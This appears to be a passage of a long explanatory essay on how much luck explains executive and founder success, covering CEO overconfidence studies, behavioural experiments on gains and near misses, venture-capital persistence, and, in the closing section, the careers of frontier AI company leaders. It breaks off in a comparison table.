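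Companies with exposed chief executives did worse on average, and their results also varied more. Before any adjustment, their yearly returns had a standard deviation of 83 points, against 74 for other companies. A chief executive's exposure to one site made a company about 40 per cent more likely to receive a takeover bid, which often happens to companies that have done badly. But it also raised the company's chance of a place in the top 50 of *Fortune*'s list of America's most admired companies by almost one percentage point in a given year. That is a large increase, because the top 50 has room for at most one in thirty of the S&P 1500. Anyone who studied leadership by reading about admired companies would come across too many exposed chief executives and think too well of their methods.

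Boards were also more likely to dismiss these chief executives because of their average results, and one site shortened their tenure by about 3.5 per cent.

The distinction between the two kinds of decision is relevant to promotion because a manager may spend twenty years making choices that are reversible within months, then move to a post where the important choices are permanent. A good record in the first job may show a talent for quick adjustment, which helps little in the second. The two categories are rough, though, since companies can repay debt, and a layoff is an internal decision that is painful to reverse. The study cannot show whether irreversibility or something else about borrowing and acquisitions caused the poor external results.

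### Did lucky gambles win them the job?

Rau and colleagues also argue that boards promoted exposed chief executives because these people's internal gambles had paid off, and mistook the luck for skill. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that exposed chief executives take risks.

The study compares chief executives who came from inside the company with those who came from outside, so its data include nobody who was passed over. To show that promotion favours risk-takers, we would also need to know how many exposed managers competed for the job and lost. A rough comparison with the whole population points the other way. About 30.4 per cent of American babies were born in counties with an active site, but only 24.5 per cent of the chief executives were, which makes an exposed baby about a quarter less likely than an unexposed one to end up in the sample. Richer families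 may have lived elsewhere, and exposure may have held people back at school, so this doesn't refute the claim about promotion. But no one has yet observed promotion favouring risk-takers within a pool of candidates.

There is also no sign of a lucky win before promotion. While the future exposed chief executives held senior posts, their companies took longer to turn inventory into cash and sold less for each dollar of assets. Neither result seems likely to impress a board. Revenue per dollar of capital spending was higher, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for changes in inventory and investment. The efficiency gains came only after the promotion. Rau and colleagues interpret this sequence as taking on risk and later benefiting from it, with the amount of cash tied up peaking two to three years before promotion. But they also report that the pre-promotion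 differences, taken together, are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and use this to show that the companies had been on similar paths. That is hard to reconcile with unusual risk-taking in the same years.

Company accounts also don't show who ordered the extra stock. A future chief executive may have been running a different division at the time, or may have been the finance director and opposed the order. Rau and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that boards may credit a candidate with what the whole company did. That is plausible, given how football coaches react to shots that rebound off the post, but it is still a guess about the boards' reasoning.

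Boards also gave exposed chief executives pay packages that gained about 23 per cent less from a more volatile share price. Rau and colleagues take this as a sign that boards recognised these executives' appetite for risk and tried to restrain it. If so, the boards probably did not select for that appetite unknowingly.

### Instruments and sudden deaths

Two further tests address a different worry, that risky companies simply choose risky chief executives. Neither examines promotion itself.

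In the first, Rau and colleagues used two instruments. An instrument is something that changes a person's exposure and affects the present behaviour of the company they run only through that exposure, so the company's own preferences cannot distort the comparison. One was the birth county's share of all births in its state that year. The other was the party of the state's governor just before the birth, because Republican governors tended to regulate polluters less strictly. The results mostly went in the same direction as the ordinary estimates, and debt, share price volatility and unrelated acquisitions all increased.

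The effects estimated with the instruments are too large to be the effects of a chemical dump on a future executive's temperament. The effect on debt is 17 times as large as the ordinary estimate. A single site would raise a company's long-term debt by 54 per cent of its assets, when the average company owes 21 per cent, and would add 13 percentage points to the interest on its new bonds. A county with a growing share of births is probably changing in many other ways, and the instrument may reflect some of those changes. Rau and colleagues found no clear link between the instruments and local poverty, employment or earnings, but a county's schools, industries and networks of contacts could matter too.

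For the second test, Rau and colleagues compared companies in the three years before and the three years after their chief executive died suddenly, for instance of a heart attack or in a plane crash. Risky policies should fade after the death if they came from the chief executive, but continue under the successor if they came from the board. Debt and volatility fell and profitability rose at companies that lost an exposed chief executive, compared with companies that lost an unexposed one.

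The design is clever, because a heart attack has little to do with a board's plans. But the samples are tiny, with between 44 and 274 observations, and the estimates are again too big. They imply that debt fell by 110 per cent of assets after the death of someone exposed to one site, which is about five times what an average company owes. Investors' reactions to acquisitions should have improved, but they got worse on one of the two measures. The test supports the view that chief executives personally affect their companies, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much.

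### What the pollution measures

Counties can be very large, and a mother who lived forty miles from the nearest dump counts as exposed. Random errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to produce false findings. A greater danger is that something else about the place may explain the results. To test for this, the researchers compared people born in the same county at different times and matched exposed chief executives with unexposed ones from neighbouring counties, and most results held. They also assigned the chief executives random birthplaces, which should have produced a significant result about one time in twenty. Nine of the 24 outcomes were significant more often than that, so the paper somewhat overstates the statistical significance of its findings.

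Even if the exposure itself is responsible, it may not act by changing risk tolerance. The same medical literature also links prenatal pollution to poorer attention, memory and self-control. Rau and colleagues reply that a general impairment would have led to poor results everywhere, whereas these chief executives ran their operations efficiently. That is a fair answer to the claim of general impairment, but impulsiveness could still do more harm in a takeover battle than in day-to-day operations.

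They themselves think overoptimism is the best explanation, and they reject overconfidence because of how chief executives handled their share options. An executive whose wealth is already tied up in the company should usually cash in options once the share price is far above the price at which the options let them buy. Someone who repeatedly keeps such options probably thinks the shares are a better or safer investment than they are. Exposed chief executives were less likely than others to do this, although the difference disappeared in one of the four versions of the analysis.

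The test does not separate overoptimism from overconfidence. An overoptimistic executive, who expects the shares to keep rising, has at least as much reason to keep the options as an overconfident one, who underestimates the risk. The result therefore counts against both biases and leaves risk tolerance as a serious possible explanation. Rau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of what the chief executives expected.

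The study is still a working paper, which Rau and colleagues released through the European Corporate Governance Institute in September 2025. *Hazed and confused* (Ieong, Rau and Wu, 2023), an earlier paper on the subject, presented it as a question of how pollution affects chief executives. The argument about promotion may therefore have come after some of the results, and it needs a test on new data. The more trustworthy finding, which appears in several separate analyses, is that exposed chief executives borrow more and make more unrelated acquisitions. This is consistent with risk-takers continuing to take risks in the top job, but it is much weaker evidence of how they got there.

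### Bold chief executives and innovation

Companies may have good reasons to hire overconfident managers, despite the evidence that they do damage. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh identified overconfident chief executives by whether they held on to valuable options and, separately, by how the press described them. Between 1993 and 2003, their companies had more volatile share prices, but they also spent more on research and obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

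Overconfident chief executives got more innovation out of a given amount of research spending, so bigger budgets explain only part of their extra patents. This is consistent with Goel and Thakor's argument that moderate overconfidence can offset a manager's natural caution.

The option measure may reflect inside knowledge instead of overconfidence. A chief executive who knows that the laboratory is close to a breakthrough has good reason to keep the options, and the patents will follow whether or not that person is overconfident. The press measure partly avoids this problem, though journalists may also call somebody confident because the research is going well. A company can also produce many patents without its shareholders benefiting much.

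Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh found the advantage only in innovative industries. The case for a bold chief executive is therefore much stronger at a drug company than at a grocery chain, where there is little to discover and the extra volatility brings no benefit.

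## Does a run of success make people take bigger risks?

*Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* cites 2013 research which found that chief executives are more optimistic and less risk-averse than the general public. They may have been like that before they succeeded, or success may have changed them. A board should be able to see from a candidate's early career whether they have always been bold, but it may get no warning before the appointment that success will make a careful candidate reckless.

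Goel and Thakor assume that managers are already bold or cautious when they enter the promotion contest, and Rau and colleagues' work on prenatal pollution is some evidence for this. But winning could also change people's willingness to take risks, and researchers have studied several ways this might happen.

### Taking credit for success

People tend to credit their successes to their own ability and blame their failures on circumstances, a habit psychologists call self-attribution bias. In *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001), the finance scholars Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean modelled how this bias could affect traders who start out not knowing how able they are. In each period, the traders receive information about a share, trade on it, and then find out whether it was right. Able traders get good information more often, so traders can learn about their ability from their record,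 but they give their successes too much weight.

Suppose half of all traders are able and make the right call 60 per cent of the time, while the others are right 40 per cent of the time. A right call should multiply the odds that a trader is able by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and a wrong call should divide them by 1.5. A biased trader correctly divides the odds by 1.5 after a wrong call, but multiplies them by 1.65 after a right one, which is 10 per cent too much. The table follows a less able trader who is right exactly 40 per cent of the time.

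| Calls so far | Right calls | Correct probability that the trader is able | Trader's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 45% |
| 20 | 8 | 16% | 30% |
| 50 | 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 40 | under 0.1% | 1% |

The error grows from about 5 points to about 13 over the first twenty calls, then shrinks as failures accumulate. In Gervais and Odean's model, overconfidence also rises early in a career, on average, and then falls with experience. A stronger bias can prevent the correction. If the trader gave each success 25 per cent too much weight, the estimate after 100 calls would be 69 per cent and still rising.

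Traders who overestimate the quality of their information trade too heavily and earn less on average. But many rich traders would still be overconfident, because a run of successes produces both wealth and overconfidence.

A trader might make twenty decisions in a month, while a chief executive might take ten years to buy five companies and may never reach the point where experience helps. A review by Marius Guenzel and Ulrike Malmendier, described in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, gives this lack of practice as one reason chief executives do not learn to overcome their biases. Another is that nobody can easily tell how much of a company's result came from one person's decision, which makes it easy to take credit.

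Private investors seem to learn in a similarly lopsided way. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025) combined a survey of Dutch investors with their trading records, and ran an experiment to test causation. They found that investors judge their ability by their gains and losses on shares they have sold, rather than by the performance of their whole portfolio. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Someone with five winners and five losers who sells four of the winners and one of the losers will remember being right four times out of five.

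### Buying another company

Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, looked for the same process in chief executives' histories of buying companies. On average, executives' first deal announcements had no effect on their own company's share price, but later announcements lowered it. Executives were more likely to buy again if their previous deals had done well, but shareholders still lost money on the next one, on average. The executives also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before their first, so they seem to have believed in what they were doing. The researchers concluded that success makes these executives overconfident, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*.

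Regression to the mean does not explain the losses. If the people who buy again are those whose first deal went well, and that success was pure luck, their next deals should average zero, as first deals do. If the success was partly skill, their next deals should average more than zero.

*Are Overconfident Managers Born or Made?*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports that investors anticipate deals from an acquirer's history. Suppose they think there is an even chance of a deal that would cost the company $100 million. The company's value falls by $50 million in advance and by only $50 million more when the deal is announced. Anticipation therefore makes later deals look less harmful than they are, so it can't explain why they look worse than first deals.

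Executives may instead buy the best target first and then choose from what is left, which is harder to rule out. Their later deals would then be worse even if their confidence never changed, although a careful buyer would stop once the good targets had run out. Frequent buyers may also have been overconfident all along. The average for all first deals includes deals by people who bought only one company, so the case that success made frequent buyers overconfident depends on whether their own first deals were harmless.

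Petmezas and Doukas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, also found lower returns for overconfident buyers. But one of their two signs of overconfidence was having made many deals, so it is hard to tell whether the overconfidence or the deals came first. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026), however, argues that overconfident CEOs can do better than others in acquisition waves, when many companies are buying at once.

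### Playing with the winnings

Success can also increase risk-taking in people who don't overestimate their skill. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described this in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). In one problem associated with that work, business students playing for real money could take an even chance of winning or losing $9. Seventy per cent of those who had just won $30 took the bet, compared with 40 per cent of those who had just lost $30.

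Thaler and Johnson argue that people who are ahead treat a loss as giving back part of their winnings, which hurts less than losing their own money. Further gains still count in full, so the same bet looks more attractive. This is a change in risk tolerance, because the winners can see the odds and have no reason to misjudge them.

Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, gave the same problems to about 500 Americans online, who only imagined the win or the loss. Twenty-eight per cent took the bet after a win and 17 per cent after a loss. The difference was in the same direction as in the original result, but most people refused the bet even after a win. The study had no version without an earlier win or loss, so the gap could come from winners becoming bolder, losers becoming more cautious, or both.

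Losing can make people cautious, but Thaler and Johnson found that people who are behind will gamble for a chance to get back to where they started. After a $30 loss, 60 per cent of the students preferred a one-in-three chance of winning $30 to a certain $10. In Li and Feldman's replication only 24 per cent did, but that was still more than the 17 per cent who took the $9 bet after a loss.

*How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, a study of individual bettors at horse races, found that they made riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses. It notes that other studies have found the opposite. Money people receive without taking a risk, such as a fee for taking part in an experiment, seems to increase risk-taking more reliably than money they have won by taking one.

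The bettors mostly spent what they had won, so the size of their winnings limited the effect. For an executive who joins an old company, the limit might be last year's extra profit. A founder who started with almost nothing might regard the entire company as winnings, although nobody has tested this on founders.

### Near misses

People in the betting experiments knew whether they had won or lost, but a manager who ignores a safety problem and gets away with it may not realise that luck was involved. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission, whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure in different versions. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success,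 and much lower after a failure.

Dillon and Tinsley then asked people to decide for themselves whether to drive a Mars rover on through dangerous conditions. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those people were more likely to choose the riskier course. They felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think the probability of failure had fallen.

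A near miss can be a reason to feel less safe. Suppose a spacecraft has a fault that appears in either one launch in a hundred or ten in a hundred, that engineers think the two rates equally likely, and that a quarter of launches with the fault end in disaster. Before the first launch, the risk of disaster is about 1.4 per cent. If the fault then appears but does no harm, the higher rate becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and the risk for the next launch rises to about 2.3 per cent. A manager who records that launch as a success will lower the estimate of risk when it should be raised.

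A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk the next time, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

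### Quitting after a bad start

Bad luck can affect who keeps taking large risks as much as good luck does. People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. Someone who overrates a risky option therefore keeps trying it and eventually learns the truth, but someone who underrates it after a bad start stops trying it and never does. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on any stove again, even a cold one.

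Suppose managers can repeatedly take a risk that gains one point 60 per cent of the time and loses one point otherwise. Each manager stops for good as soon as their losses outnumber their gains. Forty per cent quit after the first attempt, rising to two-thirds in the long run, although the risk gains points on average and all the managers are equally skilled.

After three attempts, about half of the managers are left, and they have succeeded 81 per cent of the time. If they judge the risk by their own experience and overlook the colleagues who quit, they will greatly overestimate its chance of success, even without self-attribution bias. If the risk succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, a quarter of the managers are still taking it after three attempts, with a success rate so far of 75 per cent. All of them would eventually fall behind and quit, but a board may promote one of them first.

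In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell showed that a similar bias arises even when people choose an option less often after a disappointment, rather than quitting it completely.

In this example the successful managers kept taking risks as before, while the unlucky ones became cautious. Anybody who looked only at the managers still taking risks would find that nearly all of them had done well early on, and might wrongly conclude that success had made them bolder.

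### After the award

*The Superstar CEO Curse*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, compares celebrated chief executives to athletes, who have a reputation for playing worse after appearing on the cover of *Sports Illustrated*. Athletes get on the cover after an unusually good spell, so regression to the mean would produce a slump by itself. It complicates any study of celebrated executives in the same way.

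In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied more than 250 chief executives who had won awards such as a place on *BusinessWeek*'s list of best managers. Their companies did worse after the award than before it, as one would expect from regression to the mean.

Malmendier and Tate therefore also matched each winner with similar executives who had not won, using the company and executive characteristics that predict an award (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Superstar CEOs*, 2009). If half of an excellent year was luck, a winner and a non-winner with the same excellent year should both fall back by half. The winners did worse than their matches, so regression to the mean cannot explain the whole decline unless the winners had been luckier in some way that the matching missed. For example, admiring press coverage might have inflated a winner's share price, which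 could later fall even if the executive behaved no differently.

The winners did, however, spend more time on outside activities such as joining other companies' boards and writing books, and their companies managed reported earnings more often. They were also paid more. Malmendier and Tate found the strongest effects in weakly governed companies, although executives there were no more likely to win awards. Regression to the mean should not depend on how closely a board supervises its chief executive, so this difference is good evidence that status itself causes some of the damage.

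But none of these changes amounts to taking bigger risks. An executive who neglects the company to write a book may be distracted or complacent without being bolder, so the study is better evidence that success changes people than that it makes them take bigger risks.

### Which came first?

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure people's risk-taking before their first big result, then follow both the winners and the losers. The winners and losers would also need to differ only by luck. The explanations predict different changes:

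| Explanation | Before the first result | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold people win | Future top performers already take more risk | No change | No change |
| Winning makes people bold | No difference | More risk | No change |
| Losing makes people careful | No difference | No change | Less risk |

No study has done this for people who went on to lead large companies. The near-miss experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, because the experimenters controlled who learned about the lucky escapes. But participants made their choice soon afterwards, with no career at stake. Billett and Qian observed real careers but could not assign good and bad luck to the executives.

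The explanations can all be true at once. Someone with an early taste for risk may win, become more confident, and watch more cautious rivals drop out after their first failure. Success may also mostly let people keep the habits they already had. Amore and Schwenen's finding that lucky executives who had invested heavily did so again in their next job would fit this, but the study's measure of luck is too doubtful to settle the question.

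## How much of success in start-ups and venture capital is luck?

A founder becomes chief executive by starting the company, so no board compares them with other candidates first. But venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies that are not yet on the stock market, still choose which founders to fund, and engineers and customers choose which ones to trust. Studies of promotion and executive pay don't help much in judging how luck affects these choices.

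Investors favour founders who have started a company before. Walker (2025), in *Repeat Founders Now Get Majority of Early-Stage Capital*, reports figures from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups. In 2025, people who had already founded a venture-backed company received more than half of the money in the earliest funding rounds but raised only about 40 per cent of those rounds. Their average round was therefore about one and a half times as large as a first-time founder's.

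When a founder starts another company, most of the money comes from new investors. Hebert, Tookes and Yimfor (2024), in *Financing The Next VC-Backed Startup*, found that only 1 per cent of investors backed the same founder again after a failure, and only 4 per cent after a success. The new investors know how the founder's last company turned out but did not watch the founder run it, so they have to rely heavily on the result.

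A past success also puts a founder in charge of other people's money sooner. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) found that experienced founders got their first venture money when the new company was 20 months old on average, compared with 37 months for first-timers. Those with a past success raised it at an even earlier stage of development, but they gave up about as much of the company per dollar as other founders did. Investors also often replace founders with professional managers, so a past success mainly gives a founder the chance to start at the top again, before the new company has any results.

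### A few companies hold most of the value

Y Combinator is a Californian programme that gives start-ups early money and advice. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reports that the top 0.5 per cent of the companies it funded account for more than two-thirds of their total market value. In an early count by Y Combinator, the 716 companies it had funded were worth over $30 billion in total, but only three were worth more than $1 billion each. The pattern extends beyond Y Combinator. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) estimated that if SpaceX went public at a rumoured $1.5 trillion, investors would gain nearly as much exit value as from all American start-ups of the previous five years.

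Such concentration makes one or two ventures a very poor test of a founder, although, as with incomes, it does not prove that luck decides who wins. Suppose that half of all founders have a one in 150 chance of building a company in the top 0.5 per cent, and the other half have a one in 300 chance. A founder picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of being in the better half. That rises to 67 per cent if their first company reaches the top group and falls to 49.9 per cent if it doesn't. An investor learns something from a huge success, though much less than the size of the fortune suggests, and almost nothing from the lack of one.

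### Do successful founders succeed again?

Less extreme successes are common enough to analyse statistically. Gompers and colleagues studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 American venture-backed companies started in or before 2000. They called a company successful if it had gone public (sold shares on the stock market) or filed to do so by the end of 2007. They estimated the chance of success for founders with different histories, adjusting for industry, year, location and the investors' experience.

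| Founder's history | Chance that the next company succeeds |
|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% |
| Failed before | 21.8% |
| First company | 20.9% |

(An earlier summary of the research, Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, gives 30, 20 and 18 per cent, which makes the advantage over first-timers look larger.)

Experience alone seems to help very little, because founders who had failed before did only slightly better than first-time founders. Founders who had succeeded before did clearly better, but about 70 per cent of them still failed to take their next company public.

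The formula for estimating skill from results can turn this gap into a share of the variance. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a founder's next chance of success is 0.085 higher after a success than after a failure, so lasting differences between founders account for roughly 8.5 per cent of the variance in the results of single companies. The other 91.5 per cent is an upper limit on luck's share, partly because the estimates had already controlled for some lasting advantages, such as better investors.

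That small share is compatible with large differences between founders. If the average chance of success is 25 per cent, the share implies that founders' true chances have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. One founder might have a 12 per cent chance and another 38 per cent, a difference that would matter to investors. But a single success or failure is not enough to tell which founder has the better chance.

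Founders who start a second venture-backed company are not a random sample either. Gompers and colleagues suspect that the best founders are too rich or too busy to start again, and that the worst cannot raise the money. If so, the gap between good and bad founders is wider than the table shows.

A founder's record also looks better after more attempts. Someone with a 21 per cent chance of success each time has a 51 per cent chance of at least one success in three companies. Getting more attempts depends on more than results. In a 2025 version of their study, Hebert and colleagues compared men and women who had founded the same start-up together. Investors rewarded the men for having been founders whether the company had succeeded or failed. The women raised less after a failure and no more after a success, although the researchers found no difference in quality between male and female founders.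 Failure is therefore much less likely to force out some risk-takers than others.

### Choosing the right year

The founders who succeeded twice may have been good managers, or they may have been good at choosing when and where to start. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 per cent eventually went public, compared with 18 per cent of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues used such differences to divide each founder's first result into two parts. The success rate of other start-ups in the same industry and year measures market timing, and whatever is left over measures management, including the quality of the idea. In simplified form, the division works like this:

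| First company | Result | Timing | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1983 | Went public | 52 | +48 |
| Computers, 1983 | Did not | 52 | −52 |
| Computers, 1985 | Went public | 18 | +82 |
| Computers, 1985 | Did not | 18 | −18 |

Timing and management in a founder's first company predicted success with the next one about equally well. Founders whose first company was at the 75th percentile for timing had a 30.5 per cent chance of succeeding with the next, compared with 23.7 per cent at the 25th percentile. For management, the figures were 30.5 and 23.4 per cent.

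Gompers and colleagues argue that starting a company in a good year is a skill rather than luck, because founders who timed their first company well tended to do so again. Ten extra points for timing in the first company were associated with 1.7 extra points in the next. That falls to 1.1 points after allowing for differences between industries, and to a statistically insignificant 0.2 after also allowing for differences between years.

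This is weak evidence of a talent for timing. About 61 per cent of the founders stayed in the same industry for their second company, which they started about five years after the first. A founder who went into computers in a good year and was still there for the Internet boom would seem to have had excellent timing twice. But a founder with a talent for timing would choose the industry and year well, so controlling for both may remove the effect of real foresight along with that of luck.

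Founders who timed their first company well also tended to outperform rivals in the same industry and year with their next one, but good management the first time did not predict good timing later. If timing and management were both signs of one general ability, each should have predicted the other. Gompers and colleagues therefore think that "success breeds success" is a better explanation. For example, a hospital may hesitate to buy software from a company that could soon close, and the company may close because hospitals hesitate. A founder with a famous success can overcome this problem, since customers and engineers expect others to join too. Their confidence then helps the company succeed, even if the founder's first success was luck. This effect is stronger if successful founders really are slightly more able, because the extra resources magnify a small difference. The researchers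 had no data on customers or recruits, so they inferred this mechanism from the pattern of results.

Timing makes it particularly hard to tell how much of a recent success in AI was luck. *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI companies received 82.7 per cent of venture investment in American companies in the first three quarters of 2026. A founder who raised a fortune in that market should get credit only for doing better than other AI founders of the same year. Most of the success also exists only on paper. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* counts 945 private companies valued at $5.3 trillion in total, and investors have turned almost none of that into cash. A valuation reflects what investors believe about a company, and their belief can help make itself true because the company can use their money to hire the people it needs to succeed.

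### Venture firms that won early

Investors have longer records than founders, because one venture firm may back a hundred companies. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) followed 895 American venture firms that invested between 1961 and 2008 to see whether those whose first ten investments did well kept doing well.

For a time, venture capital firms with more early successes also had more success with their later investments. About 19 per cent of the later investments went public. The table shows how much that chance rose for each additional company that had gone public among a firm's first ten investments.

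| Later investments | Compared with investments of the same | Increase for each early success |
|---|---|---|
| All | Year | 1.5 points |
| All | Year, state, industry and stage | 0.8 points |
| 11th to 30th | Year, state, industry and stage | 0.7 points |
| 31st to 60th | Year, state, industry and stage | 0.5 points |
| 61st to 100th | Year, state, industry and stage | 0.25 points (not significant) |

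The first figure is about 8 per cent of the usual success rate. About half of the advantage disappears when the comparison is with similar companies in the same place and year. Nearly all of it is gone by about the 60th investment. Only a little of this decline came from unsuccessful firms dropping out. Most came from early winners and early losers moving towards the same average, as regression to the mean predicts.

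To find out whether the early winners had been good at picking companies, Nanda and colleagues looked at how *other* venture firms' companies had done in the same states, industries, years and stages of development as each firm's early investments. A firm's talent for spotting or advising start-ups cannot have affected companies it never invested in. Yet those companies' results predicted the firm's later success about as well as its own early results did. The best firms may have gone to the most promising places from the start, which could also explain this pattern. Nanda and colleagues checked how strong such an effect would have to be to overturn their finding, and the finding held even when they allowed for a large one.

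When the early winners moved into states, industries or stages that were new to them, they chose no better than other firms. This suggests that they had no special skill at spotting promising places to invest.

Firms did change how they invested after early successes. They joined larger groups of investors, put in more money and became better connected. They also backed fewer companies in the first funding round, when it is hardest to tell good ones from bad. Nanda and colleagues conclude that early success gave the firms access to better deals. Anyone can buy a listed company's shares, but a promising start-up can turn investors away, and founders will accept a lower price from a prestigious investor. Better access would also explain why successful venture firms stay ahead for years, while successful managers of ordinary share funds hardly do so at all.

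The study had no data on which deals each firm had the chance to join, so the evidence for better access is indirect. It also measured success by how many companies went public or found a buyer, not by how much money the investors made. This measure leaves out a firm's skill at putting more money into its best companies and abandoning the worst.

### The evidence for skill

Founders who outperformed other start-ups from the same industry and year with their first company tended to do so again with their second, which a favourable market cannot explain. This repeated success is the best evidence in these studies that founders differ in ability, although a reputation from the first company may have helped the second.

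Knowledge of an industry also seems to help. *Experience Matters* (2025), a research summary from the Singapore university NTU, reports that founders are significantly more likely to succeed if they have worked in a related industry. Their earlier jobs give them contacts and knowledge, but can also tie them too closely to the industry's habits. Gompers and colleagues cite a similar finding that medical device start-ups founded by former employees of prominent companies did better on several measures. Founders have this kind of advantage before their first success, so it cannot be a result of that success.

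Investors, too, seem able to recognise some of the better applicants. First-time founders had a 20.9 per cent chance of success when backed by a more experienced venture firm and 14.3 per cent when backed by a less experienced one. For founders who had already succeeded, the investors' experience made almost no difference (32.2 against 31.6 per cent). Gompers and colleagues see this as a sign that experienced investors are better at judging founders who have no record, whereas anyone can see a past success. If Nanda and colleagues are right, though, the experienced firms may have had more good founders to choose from.

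Evidence from outside venture capital avoids that problem. A reader commenting on Daniel and Todd's article describes a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Many inventors ignored a bad rating and went ahead, so the ratings could be checked against results. The commercial success rate was 55 per cent for the top-rated inventions and zero for the lowest-rated. Another reader noted that the raters could pick out the top 2 per cent but hardly distinguished between the inventions in the rest of the top fifth.

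The programme judged inventions, not people, and commercial success is much easier to achieve than becoming one of Y Combinator's three giants. In the discussion, Todd said he thought many things predict which start-ups will be among the best few per cent, but that success beyond that point is "mostly luck". His claim about luck is an informed guess, but it fits the tournament simulations, in which the finalists were all talented and the winner often depended on luck.

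### How much of the persistence luck can explain

The role of luck in venture firms' success can be roughly estimated. Place, time, industry and stage account for about half of the early winners' later advantage. Changes in how these firms invested account for 57 to 74 per cent of the remainder, according to Nanda and colleagues. Together, these factors explain between 78 and 87 per cent of the advantage without any lasting talent for picking or advising companies.

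The true share of luck could be lower, because waiting for later funding rounds may be a wise choice as well as a privilege, and the calculation does not count it as skill. Luck's share could also be higher if the unexplained remainder includes forms of access that the researchers could not measure.

The range of possible answers is much wider for founders. The timing and management of a founder's first company predicted the second company's result about equally well. If good timing was pure luck that later attracted resources, luck can explain about half of the persistence in founders' success. It can explain more if doing better than rivals was also partly luck, and very little if timing is a real skill. Nobody has yet separated these possibilities. None of the studies measured how risky the founders' decisions were, so they cannot show whether successful founders took bigger risks than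 those who failed.

An investor who only wants a good return can reasonably back a founder who was merely lucky, because the engineers and customers attracted by that luck can help the next company succeed. But if a founder's first success brought the money and people that made the second possible, the two together are weaker evidence of good judgement than two independent successes would be.

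## Are the leaders of frontier AI companies people whose gambles paid off?

Thousands of founders and executives leave enough records for statistics, but only about half a dozen people lead frontier AI companies. Anyone who wants to know whether luck put them there has to look at their careers one by one. Four things would have to be true of a leader who rose through a lucky gamble:

1. The leader made a large bet whose odds were uncertain at the time.
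2. The bet succeeded.
3. The success gave the leader the present post, or turned a minor post into a powerful one.
4. Comparable people who made similar bets and lost are out of sight.

Sam Altman still runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and appeared at an Amazon conference at the start of December (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*). Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

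Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, with his rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026. xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). In *AI* (2026), the technology analyst Parekh puts Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX at 84 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now Meta, which trains its own large models.

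| | Bets that paid off | Bets that failed or disappointed | What people knew beforehand | Route to the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Large language models; an early stake in the payments company Stripe | Loopt, a location-sharing app; robotics at OpenAI | Many researchers and investors thought bigger models were the wrong approach | Ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, co-founded OpenAI in 2015, became its chief executive in 2019 |
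| Amodei | Large language models; leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic | A hope that AI laboratories would cooperate instead of racing | His own team had measured how models improve with size | Led research at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Hassabis | DeepMind; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Elixir Studios, a games company that closed in 2005; doubts about large language models | Few investors in 2010 would pay for research on general AI | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 |
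| Musk | SpaceX and the car maker Tesla | SpaceX's first three rocket launches; OpenAI, whose board he left in 2018 | Musk says he gave SpaceX and Tesla about a one in ten chance each | Founded xAI in 2023, already one of the richest people in the world |
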